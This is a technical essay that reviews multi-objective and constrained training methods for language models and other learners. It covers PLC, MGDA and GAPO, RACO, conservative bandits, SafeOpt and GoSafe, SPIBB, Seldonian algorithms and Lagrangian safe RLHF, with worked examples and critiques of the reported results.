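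In the earlier barrier model, weighted-sum training with equal weights also stopped at $x = 0.5$. The gradients there are −5 and 5, the surplus is 2.5, and a model that is better on both losses exists at $x = 3$. A threshold of 1 would separate this case from the harmless example, but only by luck, because multiplying both objectives in the harmless example by ten raises its surplus to 5 without changing the choice. When two gradients cancel, the surplus is one gradient's length times its weight. It measures how strongly the objectives conflict at that point and can't be used to tell whether a better model exists beyond the barrier.

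The definition of a risk-averse equilibrium also misses some points where training gets stuck. At $x = 0$ in the barrier model, the second loss has a zero gradient and the first does not, so the weighted sum still has a slope. The model there is therefore not in a risk-averse equilibrium, even though it is dominated and MGDA cannot move away from it.

In their first theorem, Tan and colleagues prove that PLC's update is not zero at a risk-averse equilibrium. The gains and losses cancel exactly in the weighted sum, so shrinking the losses leaves part of the gains. But the remaining gains push training away from good stopping points as well as bad ones. In the example with $J_1$ and $J_2$, a move from 0.5 to 1 raises $J_2$ from −0.25 to 0 but lowers $J_1$ from −0.25 to −1, and nothing later restores $J_1$.

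A lemma is supposed to show that the move improves the weighted sum, but it assumes that the sum curves upwards in the direction favoured by the winning objectives. In the example, the sum curves downwards, and a step of length $h$ in either direction lowers it by $h^2$. The sum also curves downwards at the barrier model's trap, which is a local peak. PLC is meant for local peaks next to valleys, but the lemma excludes them. It covers saddle points instead, where the weighted sum starts to rise as soon as training moves in the right direction.

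The convergence theorem concerns what Tan and colleagues call a *Pareto consensus equilibrium*, a point where the weighted sum's gradient is roughly zero and the surplus is small for every objective. The simple example has no such point if "small" means below 0.5, because the gradient is zero only at $x = 0.5$. To prove convergence, they assume that all advantages shrink near the optimum, which returns the masks to 1 and turns leniency off.

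Advantages fade only if the objectives stop disagreeing. Consider two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ with equal weights, and a policy $\pi^*$ that can assign any probabilities to whole answers. For the best KL-penalised policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)}{2} - \text{constant}$$

Subtracting this penalty from each reward, and then subtracting the average over answers, leaves the advantages

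$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta(y) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta]\big), \qquad A_2 = -A_1, \qquad \Delta = r_1 - r_2$$

Even at the optimum of the weighted sum, one objective gains whenever the other loses. The masks therefore stay active and push the policy away from that optimum, unless the gap between the two rewards is the same for every answer.

Tan and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They write that leniency may in theory stay active for a long time in noisy or non-convex problems, and they suggest a schedule that turns it off. This would make PLC more like the original lenient learners, which become stricter during training. The theorem's bound on the distortion caused by leniency is also inversely proportional to the temperature, so it is looser at the low temperatures Tan and colleagues recommend. At 0.05 it is ten times looser than at 0.5.

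### Better scores from an unclear cause

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model, on a public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 then graded the answers to 500 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the results with equal weights on the two objectives.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
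| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| Best single-objective training | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Rewarded soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

RiC (Rewards-in-Context) writes the desired reward levels into the prompt, and GAPO is the variant of MGDA that rescales gradients. PLC's model beats GAPO's on both grades and on both reward models used in training, so it dominates GAPO's by these measures. Grades vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 2.5, but over 500 prompts, a gap of 0.46 is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. However, the reported spread doesn't include differences between training runs.

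PLC also outperformed GAPO on a model with one billion parameters, averaging 7.56 to GAPO's 7.07. With humour as a third objective, the hypervolume of PLC's models was about 35 percent larger than that of GAPO's.

A model trained on a single objective, probably helpfulness, did better on average than every multi-objective method except PLC. The table labels this model as trained for harmlessness, but its helpfulness reward is 1.91, against −0.35 for the other single-objective model, so the labels look swapped. If so, the model got a harmlessness grade of 8.47 without being trained for harmlessness, which means the two objectives barely conflict in this test, at least by the judge's grades. The test can therefore hardly show whether leniency resolves such conflicts.

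PLC and GAPO differed in their training settings as well as in how they treat conflict. PLC used a learning rate of 0.00001 for one pass through the data and a PPO clipping range of 0.2. GAPO used a quarter of that learning rate for two passes and a clipping range of 0.1. These settings are not necessarily unfair to GAPO, since Li and colleagues used an even lower rate in their own work. But it is unclear how much of the gap comes from faster training.

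GAPO as run here is also a poor proxy for a strict non-regression rule, because it computes its update from only the last trainable layer and never checks whether an objective has fallen. Even a large and reliable improvement over GAPO would not show that a strict rule had been holding training back.

The temperature experiment used humour and helpfulness as the objectives, scored by reward models.

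| Temperature | Humour | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.83 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.92 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 1.77 |

Tan and colleagues report a total of 2.72 for a temperature of 0.05, but the two scores beside it do not add up to that. With the sum corrected, a temperature of 0.01 has the highest total. They conclude that low temperatures work better, but the scores do not change smoothly. Raising the temperature gradually weakens leniency, so one would expect 0.5 to score between its neighbours, but it scored below both. The two best settings also owed their totals to different objectives, one to helpfulness and the other to humour. Differences between training runs may well be as large as the effect of temperature.

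Oddly, the paper's list of training settings gives the temperature as 0.5, the value that performed worst in the table. If the main experiments used it, their leniency was fairly mild. In the worked case above, a temperature of 0.5 keeps 62 percent of the harmlessness loss, while 0.05 keeps almost none. The good headline results would then provide little evidence about the strong leniency that worked best in the temperature experiment.

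The experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of leniency is an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Without the mask, rewards levelled off well below those of full PLC. But PLC without its mask is a weighted sum, so both versions allow regressions. The result supports masking over plain addition, at least on these rewards, but it cannot show that a strict rule stalls training or that leniency gets it moving again.

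To test that, researchers would need to train the same model several times under each of a strict rule, a weighted sum and PLC, with the same rewards and optimiser, and record every objective throughout training. If a run crossed a valley, one objective would fall and then recover to above its old level, and the final model would dominate the one trained under the strict rule. Tan and colleagues report final scores, reward distributions and how the rewards developed in the ablation, but they describe no such fall and recovery. Their final models could equally have come from steady improvement on both objectives.

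They also tested PLC with corrupted rewards, subtracting a random penalty from the rewards for 30 percent of each training batch. PLC kept a higher average reward than a weighted sum did. Leniency was originally designed for this kind of error, since a false penalty resembles a low payoff caused by a teammate's mistake. However, the corruption only lowered rewards. If a reward model mistakenly rates a harmful answer as very helpful, the inflated score also removes most of the harmlessness penalty. Wei and Luke warn about the same problem in games with random payoffs, where the highest rewards an optimistic learner sees are often due to noise.

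In one sample answer, when asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the PLC model said yes, called ticket costs an unfair tax to avoid where possible, and then recommended paying all fees required by law. Tan and colleagues present their samples as evidence of constructive advice. A single answer proves little, but this one contradicts itself while partly serving each objective, as one might expect from a mask that allows losses token by token.

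### Common descent, weighted sums and everything between

Methods that look for a common descent direction mostly don't do badly, which suggests that strict protection doesn't regularly stall language-model training. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, for helpfulness and harmlessness and scored it with the reward models used in training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
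|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p$ = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |
| GAPO, $p$ = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |

These two objectives conflicted severely in the single-objective runs, but plain MGDA still tripled both scores. Its final model was dominated, since both versions of GAPO beat it on both objectives. But GAPO also looks for a common descent direction and did not need to permit regressions, so MGDA fell short in this case because of how it chose among directions that harm neither objective.

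Li and colleagues also compared P-GAPO, which sums normalised gradients using weights set by the user, with an ordinary weighted sum of rewards. P-GAPO was mostly better when helpfulness had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Someone who mainly cares about one objective may therefore gain nothing from a more elaborate method.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, keeping the training procedure fixed and changing only how they combined the gradients. They trained two small models on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows the change in net win rate (wins minus losses) from the starting model, in percentage points.

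| Way of combining objectives | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | +2.3 | +4.7 |
| More weight on higher losses (GroupDRO) | +1.5 | +3.2 |
| Equal-weight sum | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| One preference from summed scores | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| MGDA on normalised gradients | +0.6 | +4.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled did best on both models. It also beat the equal-weight sum on all four objectives, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, and scored no lower than the starting model on any of them. This is evidence against the claim that looking for common descent leads to poor compromises. But it doesn't support a strict rule either, because MGDA-Decoupled doesn't guarantee a common descent direction. The version with normalised gradients does guarantee one, to first order, and it roughly tied with the equal-weight sum.

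These differences are small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested significance only against the starting model, so the ranking among the trained models could be partly due to chance. The objectives also overlap heavily, as honesty and truthfulness do, and all the preference data came from the same pool of answers. Strong regularization towards the reference model aligned the gradients further, so there may have been few points where any method had to let one objective get worse temporarily to make progress.

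Chen and colleagues used objectives that conflict more. In their data on summaries of Reddit posts, the better summary was also the longer one in 60 percent of pairs, so quality and brevity often conflicted. With unequal weights, the weighted sum generally improved the favoured objective and worsened the other. Their method RACO, which corrects each step in favour of the objective doing worst, improved both. Protecting the losing objective more led to a better result here, and there was no sign that this objective had to get worse first.

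Too much protection made both objectives worse, though, when Chen and colleagues removed RACO's cap on each objective's share of the correction and set the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The correction then concentrated on the low-priority objective. This is the best evidence among these experiments that easing protection can help every objective, including the one that loses protection. But the cap only limits how strongly a step favours the weaker objective, whereas PLC's mask can cancel that objective's losses.

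RACO's results on safety were more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two rival methods, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won most of the comparisons, but on two of the four models its win rate fell below 50 percent in several comparisons where harmlessness had at least half the weight. The lowest rate was 43 percent. Chen and colleagues explain that in these cases RACO traded a little harmlessness for a much larger gain in helpfulness. Harmlessness had not recovered by the end of training, so whether the trade was worthwhile depends on the weights the user intended.

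## What does it cost to stay above a baseline while learning?

The harm from a fall in one objective depends on who uses the model while its score is down. If a system learns while it serves people, a limit on losses has to hold at every moment, because people use every intermediate version. The limit has to hold only at the end if a laboratory trains in private and releases only the final model. Constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one reward while keeping others within limits, covers both cases, but meeting the limit requires very different sacrifices in each.

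### Saving up for experiments

The simplest model of learning while in use is the *multi-armed bandit*. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and receives a reward, but learns nothing about the others. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with picking the best option every time.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a default option with a known average reward. Their example is a company that wants to try new versions of its web page but can never afford to fall more than 10 percent below its current revenue. If the default earns $\mu_0$ per round on average, and $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the option picked in round $s$, the rule is

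$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every round } t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerance, as a fraction of the baseline. The rule applies to the running total, so the learner can have a bad round if it has built up enough surplus in earlier rounds. Each round with the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to this surplus, which Wu and colleagues call the budget. A round with an option that earns nothing uses up $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. The learner therefore needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ rounds with the default before it can first try a completely unknown option.

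Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, does this accounting in every round. The standard algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the option whose average reward could plausibly be the highest, given the results so far. Conservative UCB calculates the lowest plausible budget after that choice. If the result is zero or more, it goes ahead, and otherwise it picks the default. With $K$ alternatives and $n$ rounds, its regret is at most of the order

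$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. UCB pays the square-root term even without a limit, so the other term is the price of caution. It is inversely proportional to the tolerance. Saving up the whole budget at the start would be much worse, because it multiplies the ordinary regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ instead of adding to it.

No algorithm that respects the limit can do much better. Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on $\alpha$, $\mu_0$ and $n$, some set of rewards forces an expected regret at least as large as each of these two amounts, with the constants rounded:

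$$\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{Kn}{51.5}}$$

The amount that does not depend on $\alpha$ is about 28 with four alternatives, a default that earns 0.5, and 10,000 rounds. The table shows the amount that depends on $\alpha$.

| Tolerance $\alpha$ | Default rounds before the first blind trial | Lower bound on regret due to caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 16 |
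| 0.001 | 999 | 155 |

At $\alpha = 0$, learning can stop. The budget starts at zero, and rounds with the default add nothing to it. The first time the learner tries option $i$, the budget becomes $\mu_i - \mu_0$, which is negative if the option is worse than the default. The learner must rule this out before trying the option, but it can only do so by trying it, so it picks the default forever. If another option would earn 0.6 instead of 0.5, the learner forgoes 0.1 in every round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

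The argument depends on the learner having no way to learn about an option except by using it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on a setting in which the learner sees what every option would have earned. In that setting, the learner can keep its total loss relative to the default below a constant, with almost no additional loss from being cautious. Most of the loss from caution therefore comes from having to use an option to learn about it. A developer who can run a new model on stored prompts, without sending the answers to anyone, is closer to this easier setting than to the bandit setting.

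A learner also loses less reward to caution when its default is good. If the default is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse, the learner soon discards those alternatives and loses little while it rebuilds its budget. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) finds the same pattern for options whose rewards depend linearly on known features. Its algorithm has to fall back on the default only a finite number of times, so the total reward lost to caution stops growing, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound for the simpler problem grows slowly with time.

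In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the default earned 0.5, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. At a tolerance of 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB without a limit. In runs of 10,000 rounds, it did worse as the tolerance approached zero. Unbalanced MOSS, which has to meet the limit on total reward only in the last round, did much better because it could explore early and make up the loss later. But their lower bound assumes only a last-round limit, so in the worst case exploring early doesn't substantially reduce the loss.

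Even when a limit on total reward is checked only at the last round, the total includes every bad round before it. The limit therefore still constrains learning while the system is in use, and is not equivalent to testing only the final model.

All these guarantees concern expected rewards, so an unlucky learner can still earn less than the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires the rewards actually received to stay above the limit, which suits fields such as health care and investment. To simplify the analysis, it assumes that the default gives a known, constant reward. If that reward varied, even a learner that always chose the default could fall below the limit by chance.

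### Safe regions with a gap between them

In a bandit, the learner can accumulate enough reward above the baseline to offset the possible loss from trying any option. This surplus doesn't help when one failure could wreck the equipment. For such cases, SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning robots, tests only settings that it can infer to be safe from earlier tests.

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. Each test measures a safety margin, which must not fall below zero, and SafeOpt assumes a limit on how fast this margin can change between settings. If the margin is at least 2 at some setting and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.5 is safe too. SafeOpt tests one of those settings, and the safe region grows. Near the edge of the region, the margin approaches zero, and so does the distance SafeOpt can safely move. If a better safe region lies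 beyond an unsafe gap, SafeOpt never reaches it. This is the same barrier as in the one-parameter example, but with a safety limit blocking the way instead of a rising loss.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, cross the gap with a backup policy. A robot usually drifts towards danger before it fails, so a safe controller can take over in time. Their method has three stages:

1. Search the known safe region, as SafeOpt does.
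2. Test safe controllers from different starting positions, to learn from which positions each of them can recover.
3. Try controllers of unknown safety anywhere in the search space. If the robot comes close to a position from which no known controller can recover, switch to a backup.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, the method returns to the earlier stages to explore it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method avoids every failure. It also finds the best safe controller, provided that this controller keeps the robot in positions from which a backup can recover.

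One test of GoSafe used a pendulum that a rotating arm has to keep upright. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started. GoSafe spent 20 experiments on that region and 100 on mapping recoverable positions before it began to search globally. It had to interrupt most of the global experiments, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A method that accepts failures found a similarly good controller after 28 experiments with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 experiments with 7 failures in another. Avoiding those failures took GoSafe well over 100 extra experiments.

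Recovery is easier in a private training run because developers can restore a saved checkpoint. In live service, restoring a checkpoint does not undo the harmful answers users have already received. GoSafe's approach would work there only if a monitor could detect a harmful answer before the system sent it.

### Matching an old policy on every objective

Hospitals and banks often have years of records from an existing policy and do not want to experiment. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) studies how to improve such a policy from its records alone. The user chooses weights for the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. But the new policy must, with high probability, perform at least about as well as the old one on every objective, which protects the user from badly chosen weights.

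SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. For each state $x$, the method chooses the probabilities $\pi(a|x)$ of the possible actions $a$ under two constraints. One keeps the new policy close to the old policy $\pi_b$ wherever the records are thin:

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a|x)-\pi_b(a|x)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The error term $e(x,a)$ is large if the records contain few examples of action $a$ in state $x$. Rarely tried actions therefore use up the allowance $\epsilon$ quickly. The other constraint prevents regression on each objective $k$:

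$$\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,A_k(x,a) \;\ge\; 0 \qquad\text{for every } k$$

The advantage $A_k(x,a)$ estimates how much better action $a$ is than the old policy's usual behaviour in state $x$. With a single objective, this constraint would be unnecessary because maximising the objective already satisfies it.

A policy that passes the advantage check in every state also passes a check on total return, at least if the estimates are exact. But a policy can pass the check on total return and still fail the advantage check. Suppose every run passes through two states. In one, a new action gains 3 on speed and loses 1 on safety. In the other, a different new action gains 3 on safety and loses 1 on speed. Adopting both would raise each total by 2, but the method rejects both because each causes a loss in its own state. The benefit of the advantage check is that it protects runs that start in any state, including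 states where a check on total return could allow losses.

The formal guarantee is weak for long-running problems. It limits the loss on each objective to $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, this limit is $100\,\epsilon v_{\max}$. No policy can lose more than $2v_{\max}$, so the guarantee adds nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.02. Satija and colleagues mostly used larger values, so the evidence for safety in those cases comes from the experiments.

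In the first experiment, an agent crossed one of 100 random ten-by-ten grids to a goal while trying to avoid pits. The old policies varied in quality, and the number of recorded runs ranged from 10 to 2,000. A new policy failed if it took longer than the old one or stepped into more pits, and the target failure rate was at most 10 percent.

- Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data it had.
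- Adding only the advantage check failed often with little data and less often with more.
- Multi-objective SPIBB stayed below 10 percent with suitable settings of $\epsilon$, and it improved more on the old policy as the data grew.

A fourth method, which checks the new policy against held-out records, also stayed below 10 percent, but it improved less than a well-tuned SPIBB.

The second experiment used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. The policies chose doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One objective rewarded survival on a scale from −100 to 100. The other penalised treatments that clinicians had rarely given in similar cases. The results are estimates from held-out patients.

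| Policy | Survival weight only: survival | Survival weight only: rare-treatment penalty | Equal weights: survival | Equal weights: rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Weighted sum with advantage check | 91.6 | 15.2 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Held-out check | 66.0 | 13.4 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

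With all the weight on survival, the weighted sum doubled the rare-treatment penalty. Its survival score implies that nearly every patient would live, which is hard to believe. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 patient states, but a policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of those 722. The SPIBB policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. Estimation errors probably account for much of the apparent gain, so a rule that keeps the policy close to clinicians' usual treatment seems sensible here.

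The rule also nearly stalled. With all the weight on survival, SPIBB barely improved on the clinicians. The held-out check scored exactly 65.95 for survival, the same figure Satija and colleagues give for the clinicians on one test set, so it may have returned the clinicians' policy unchanged.

Yet non-regression on the totals did not force this result. With equal weights, SPIBB found a policy that scored far better on both objectives, so a better policy was permitted even for someone who cared only about survival. The equal-weight result is identical with and without the closeness constraint, which suggests that the constraint hardly mattered there. In the survival-only run, the constraint probably kept the policy close to what the clinicians did because the actions that looked best were also rare. All these scores are estimates from past records, and Satija and colleagues warn that the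 policies are not ready for use on patients.

### "No solution found"

The held-out check belongs to a family called *Seldonian algorithms*, which *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduces. The user specifies which behaviour is unacceptable and its maximum allowed probability, and the algorithm must meet that requirement whatever data it receives. No algorithm can guarantee this with too little data, so a Seldonian algorithm may return "no solution found". The user can then keep the existing policy, if there is one and the application allows it.

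This answer means that the algorithm could not find a better policy and confirm its safety with the available data. Such a policy may still exist, and more data may allow the algorithm to find it and confirm that it is safe. An algorithm that always gives this answer satisfies the definition, so safety alone is a poor measure of these methods. A comparison also has to report how often each method finds a solution.

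*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to language models. Its method trains separate models of helpfulness and harm, trains a policy on both, and then tests the policy on held-out data. The limit applies only to the finished model, which goes into use only if it passes this test. In the paper's evaluations, learned scoring models and GPT rated its policies both more helpful and more harmless than those from Safe RLHF.

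### Putting a price on each limit

If only the final policy has to meet the limits, training can use a more flexible method. Suppose the task is to maximise $V_0(\pi)$, the total reward on the main objective, while every other objective $i$ reaches at least $c_i$. The *Lagrangian* turns this into a single score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V_0(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(V_i(\pi)-c_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

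Each *multiplier* $\lambda_i$ is a price for falling short of a limit. *Primal-dual* training alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and adjusting the prices:

$$\lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \max\{0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(V_i(\pi)-c_i)\}$$

The weight on a constraint rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy meets it with a margin. At each step, the policy is trained on a weighted sum of objectives, but the algorithm finds the weights from limits the developer sets.

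Let $P^*$ be the highest reward a policy can earn while satisfying the constraints. For any fixed nonnegative Lagrange multipliers, the best Lagrangian score is at least $P^*$, because a policy that satisfies the constraints never receives a net penalty. The lowest such score over all multipliers is called $D^*$. In many non-convex problems, $D^*$ exceeds $P^*$ by an amount called the *duality gap*, and then no choice of multipliers makes the Lagrangian problem equivalent to the constrained one.

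Reinforcement learning is non-convex, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof uses the policy-mixture argument to show that loosening the limits brings diminishing returns. Limits on the final policy therefore don't by themselves create places where training gets stuck, provided training can choose any policy.

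The requirement of room to spare matters for a non-regression rule. If the limits are the baseline's own scores, some policy has to beat the baseline on every protected objective at once. Any positive tolerance removes the problem, because the baseline itself then has room. If the tolerance is $s$ on every protected objective, putting the baseline $\pi_b$ into the Lagrangian at the best prices gives

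$$V_0(\pi_b) + s\sum_i\lambda_i^* \;\le\; P^*, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^* \;\le\; \frac{P^*-V_0(\pi_b)}{s}$$

The optimal Lagrange multipliers therefore sum to at most the possible gain on the main objective divided by the tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, this bound grows without limit, as the regret bound did in the bandit problem. But it limits the multipliers, not losses, and the actual multipliers may stay moderate.

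For neural networks the result is approximate. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error $\varepsilon$ in every state, the duality gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and this bound grows with the Lagrange multipliers. Paternain and colleagues also prove that primal-dual training gets close to the best value, but they assume that training nearly maximises the Lagrangian for every set of multipliers, so the proof does not cover training that gets trapped in parameter space.

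In their experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 percent probability. It eventually learned to take the safe bridge. When the researchers maximised the Lagrangian exactly, the gap practically vanished, and with single gradient steps it shrank more slowly. Policies that had to treat large groups of positions alike had larger gaps, and the crudest could not learn the task. However, the algorithm starts with Lagrange multipliers of zero, which make the unsafe bridge the best route.

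### Why training overshoots its limits

A model might answer a risky question boldly or cautiously. A bold answer earns 1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for safety, and a cautious one earns 0 and 0.3. Average safety must be at least zero, so the most helpful policy allowed answers boldly 30 percent of the time. The rewards come from a small example in Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

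A bold answer has the higher combined score if the weight on safety is below 1, and a cautious one does if it is above 1. Suppose each round of training fully maximises the combined score and then updates the weight with a step size of 0.1.

| Rounds | Price of safety | Best policy at that price | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0 to 0.98 | always bold | −0.7 |
| 16–17 | 1.05, 1.02 | always cautious | 0.3 |
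| 18 | 0.99 | always bold | −0.7 |
| 19–20 | 1.06, 1.03 | always cautious | 0.3 |

For the first 15 rounds the policy breaks the limit as badly as it can, because the penalty rises only in response to violations. After that it jumps between the extremes. In the long run about 30 percent of the rounds are bold, so the average over rounds meets the limit, but no single round produces the desired policy. A developer who releases the model from round 18, for example, gets one that is always bold.

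Smaller training steps replace the jumps with a spiral. In the simplest case, one player raises $xy$ by changing $x$, while the other lowers it by changing $y$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x$$

The squared distance from the solution at (0, 0) grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair is 64 percent farther away after 100 steps. This example leaves out the KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a single answer, but Li and colleagues point out that the Lagrange multipliers have no such pull. Standard theory therefore generally covers only the average over training, but developers release the last model.

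The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the update of the penalty weight to *integral control*, which reacts to the accumulated error. After a long violation the weight is high, and it stays high for a while after the violation ends, so the policy becomes too cautious. Engineers know this problem from thermostats and other controllers. According to the textbook, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduce overshoot and oscillation by adding a term for the current error and another for how fast it is changing.

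Li and colleagues instead use *optimistic* updates, which predict the next gradient and correct for it. In their experiments with language models, they replace the gradient $g_t$ for the price with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If a violation is shrinking, this expression is smaller than the current gradient, so the Lagrange multiplier stops rising sooner. In a version of the two-answer example with a KL penalty, standard training kept oscillating, while the optimistic method settled on the best policy. For unrestricted policies, the paper proves a bound on the distance from the best policy and multipliers that starts at a fixed constant and shrinks by a constant factor per step. For neural networks, it proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on errors in the updates.

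### What happened in language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so nobody had to decide whether a dangerous but thorough answer was "better" than a refusal. They trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict a cost, which is positive for harmful answers. Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the expected cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin.

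Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, went through three rounds of this training, with new attack prompts added after the first. Human evaluators found it considerably more helpful and harmless afterward. This shows that a limit on one objective need not prevent progress on both. It is weak evidence about strict non-regression, because the model could exceed the limit during training.

Later methods tighten the limit or apply it at a different stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. This should make it harder for very safe answers to offset harmful ones. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

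*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the constraint, changes during training. The starting model's harmfulness exceeds the limit, so the multiplier first rises, then falls once harmfulness drops below the limit. This took only 20 training steps. A looser limit made the final model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers chose the limit that gave a good balance. Choosing a limit this way still means choosing a trade-off, much as setting weights on the objectives does.

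A limit can also be set relative to an earlier model. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes an algorithm that shortens a model's written reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a tolerance of the reference model's. Both models answer each batch of questions, and the algorithm increases the weight it gives to accuracy if the new model falls short by more than the tolerance. This is a non-regression rule with a fixed baseline, but because the algorithm enforces it by adjusting a weight, accuracy can fall below the floor for some time before the weight is high enough to bring it back.

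MOPO, the method by Agnihotri and colleagues that periodically resets its floors, also uses penalties to enforce them. It learns from a fixed set of human preferences, and chance errors in that data could make a policy appear to meet a floor that it misses in use. MOPO therefore applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate, which it finds by reweighting the answers to make the objective look as bad as possible while staying close to the reference model.

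On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness, on a normalised scale. Training for helpfulness alone gave 0.76 for helpfulness, but −0.42 for humour and −0.23 for harmlessness. The rival method RiC scored 0.18 for helpfulness, 0.07 for humour and 0.20 for harmlessness, so MOPO was clearly better on the first two and slightly worse on the third. The model trained with floors was balanced in this test, but it did not dominate every rival.

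Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, rank the objectives instead of setting trade-off weights between them. Harmlessness or honesty has to reach a threshold before helpfulness counts. In practice, the model scores its own answers, and the safer of two answers becomes the preferred one for training, with helpfulness used only to break ties. Huang and colleagues report that this made models more helpful without making them less safe.

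In individual cases, however, their ranking can sacrifice a lot of one objective for a small gain in the other. Suppose one answer scores 8 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 9. The model is trained to prefer the first answer, which gives up seven points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness. The method also gives more weight to pairs whose total scores differ more, so this pair counts heavily. A filter first discards prompts for which the model cannot write a revised answer that beats all its earlier ones on both objectives, but pairs like this can still occur among the earlier answers for the prompts that remain.

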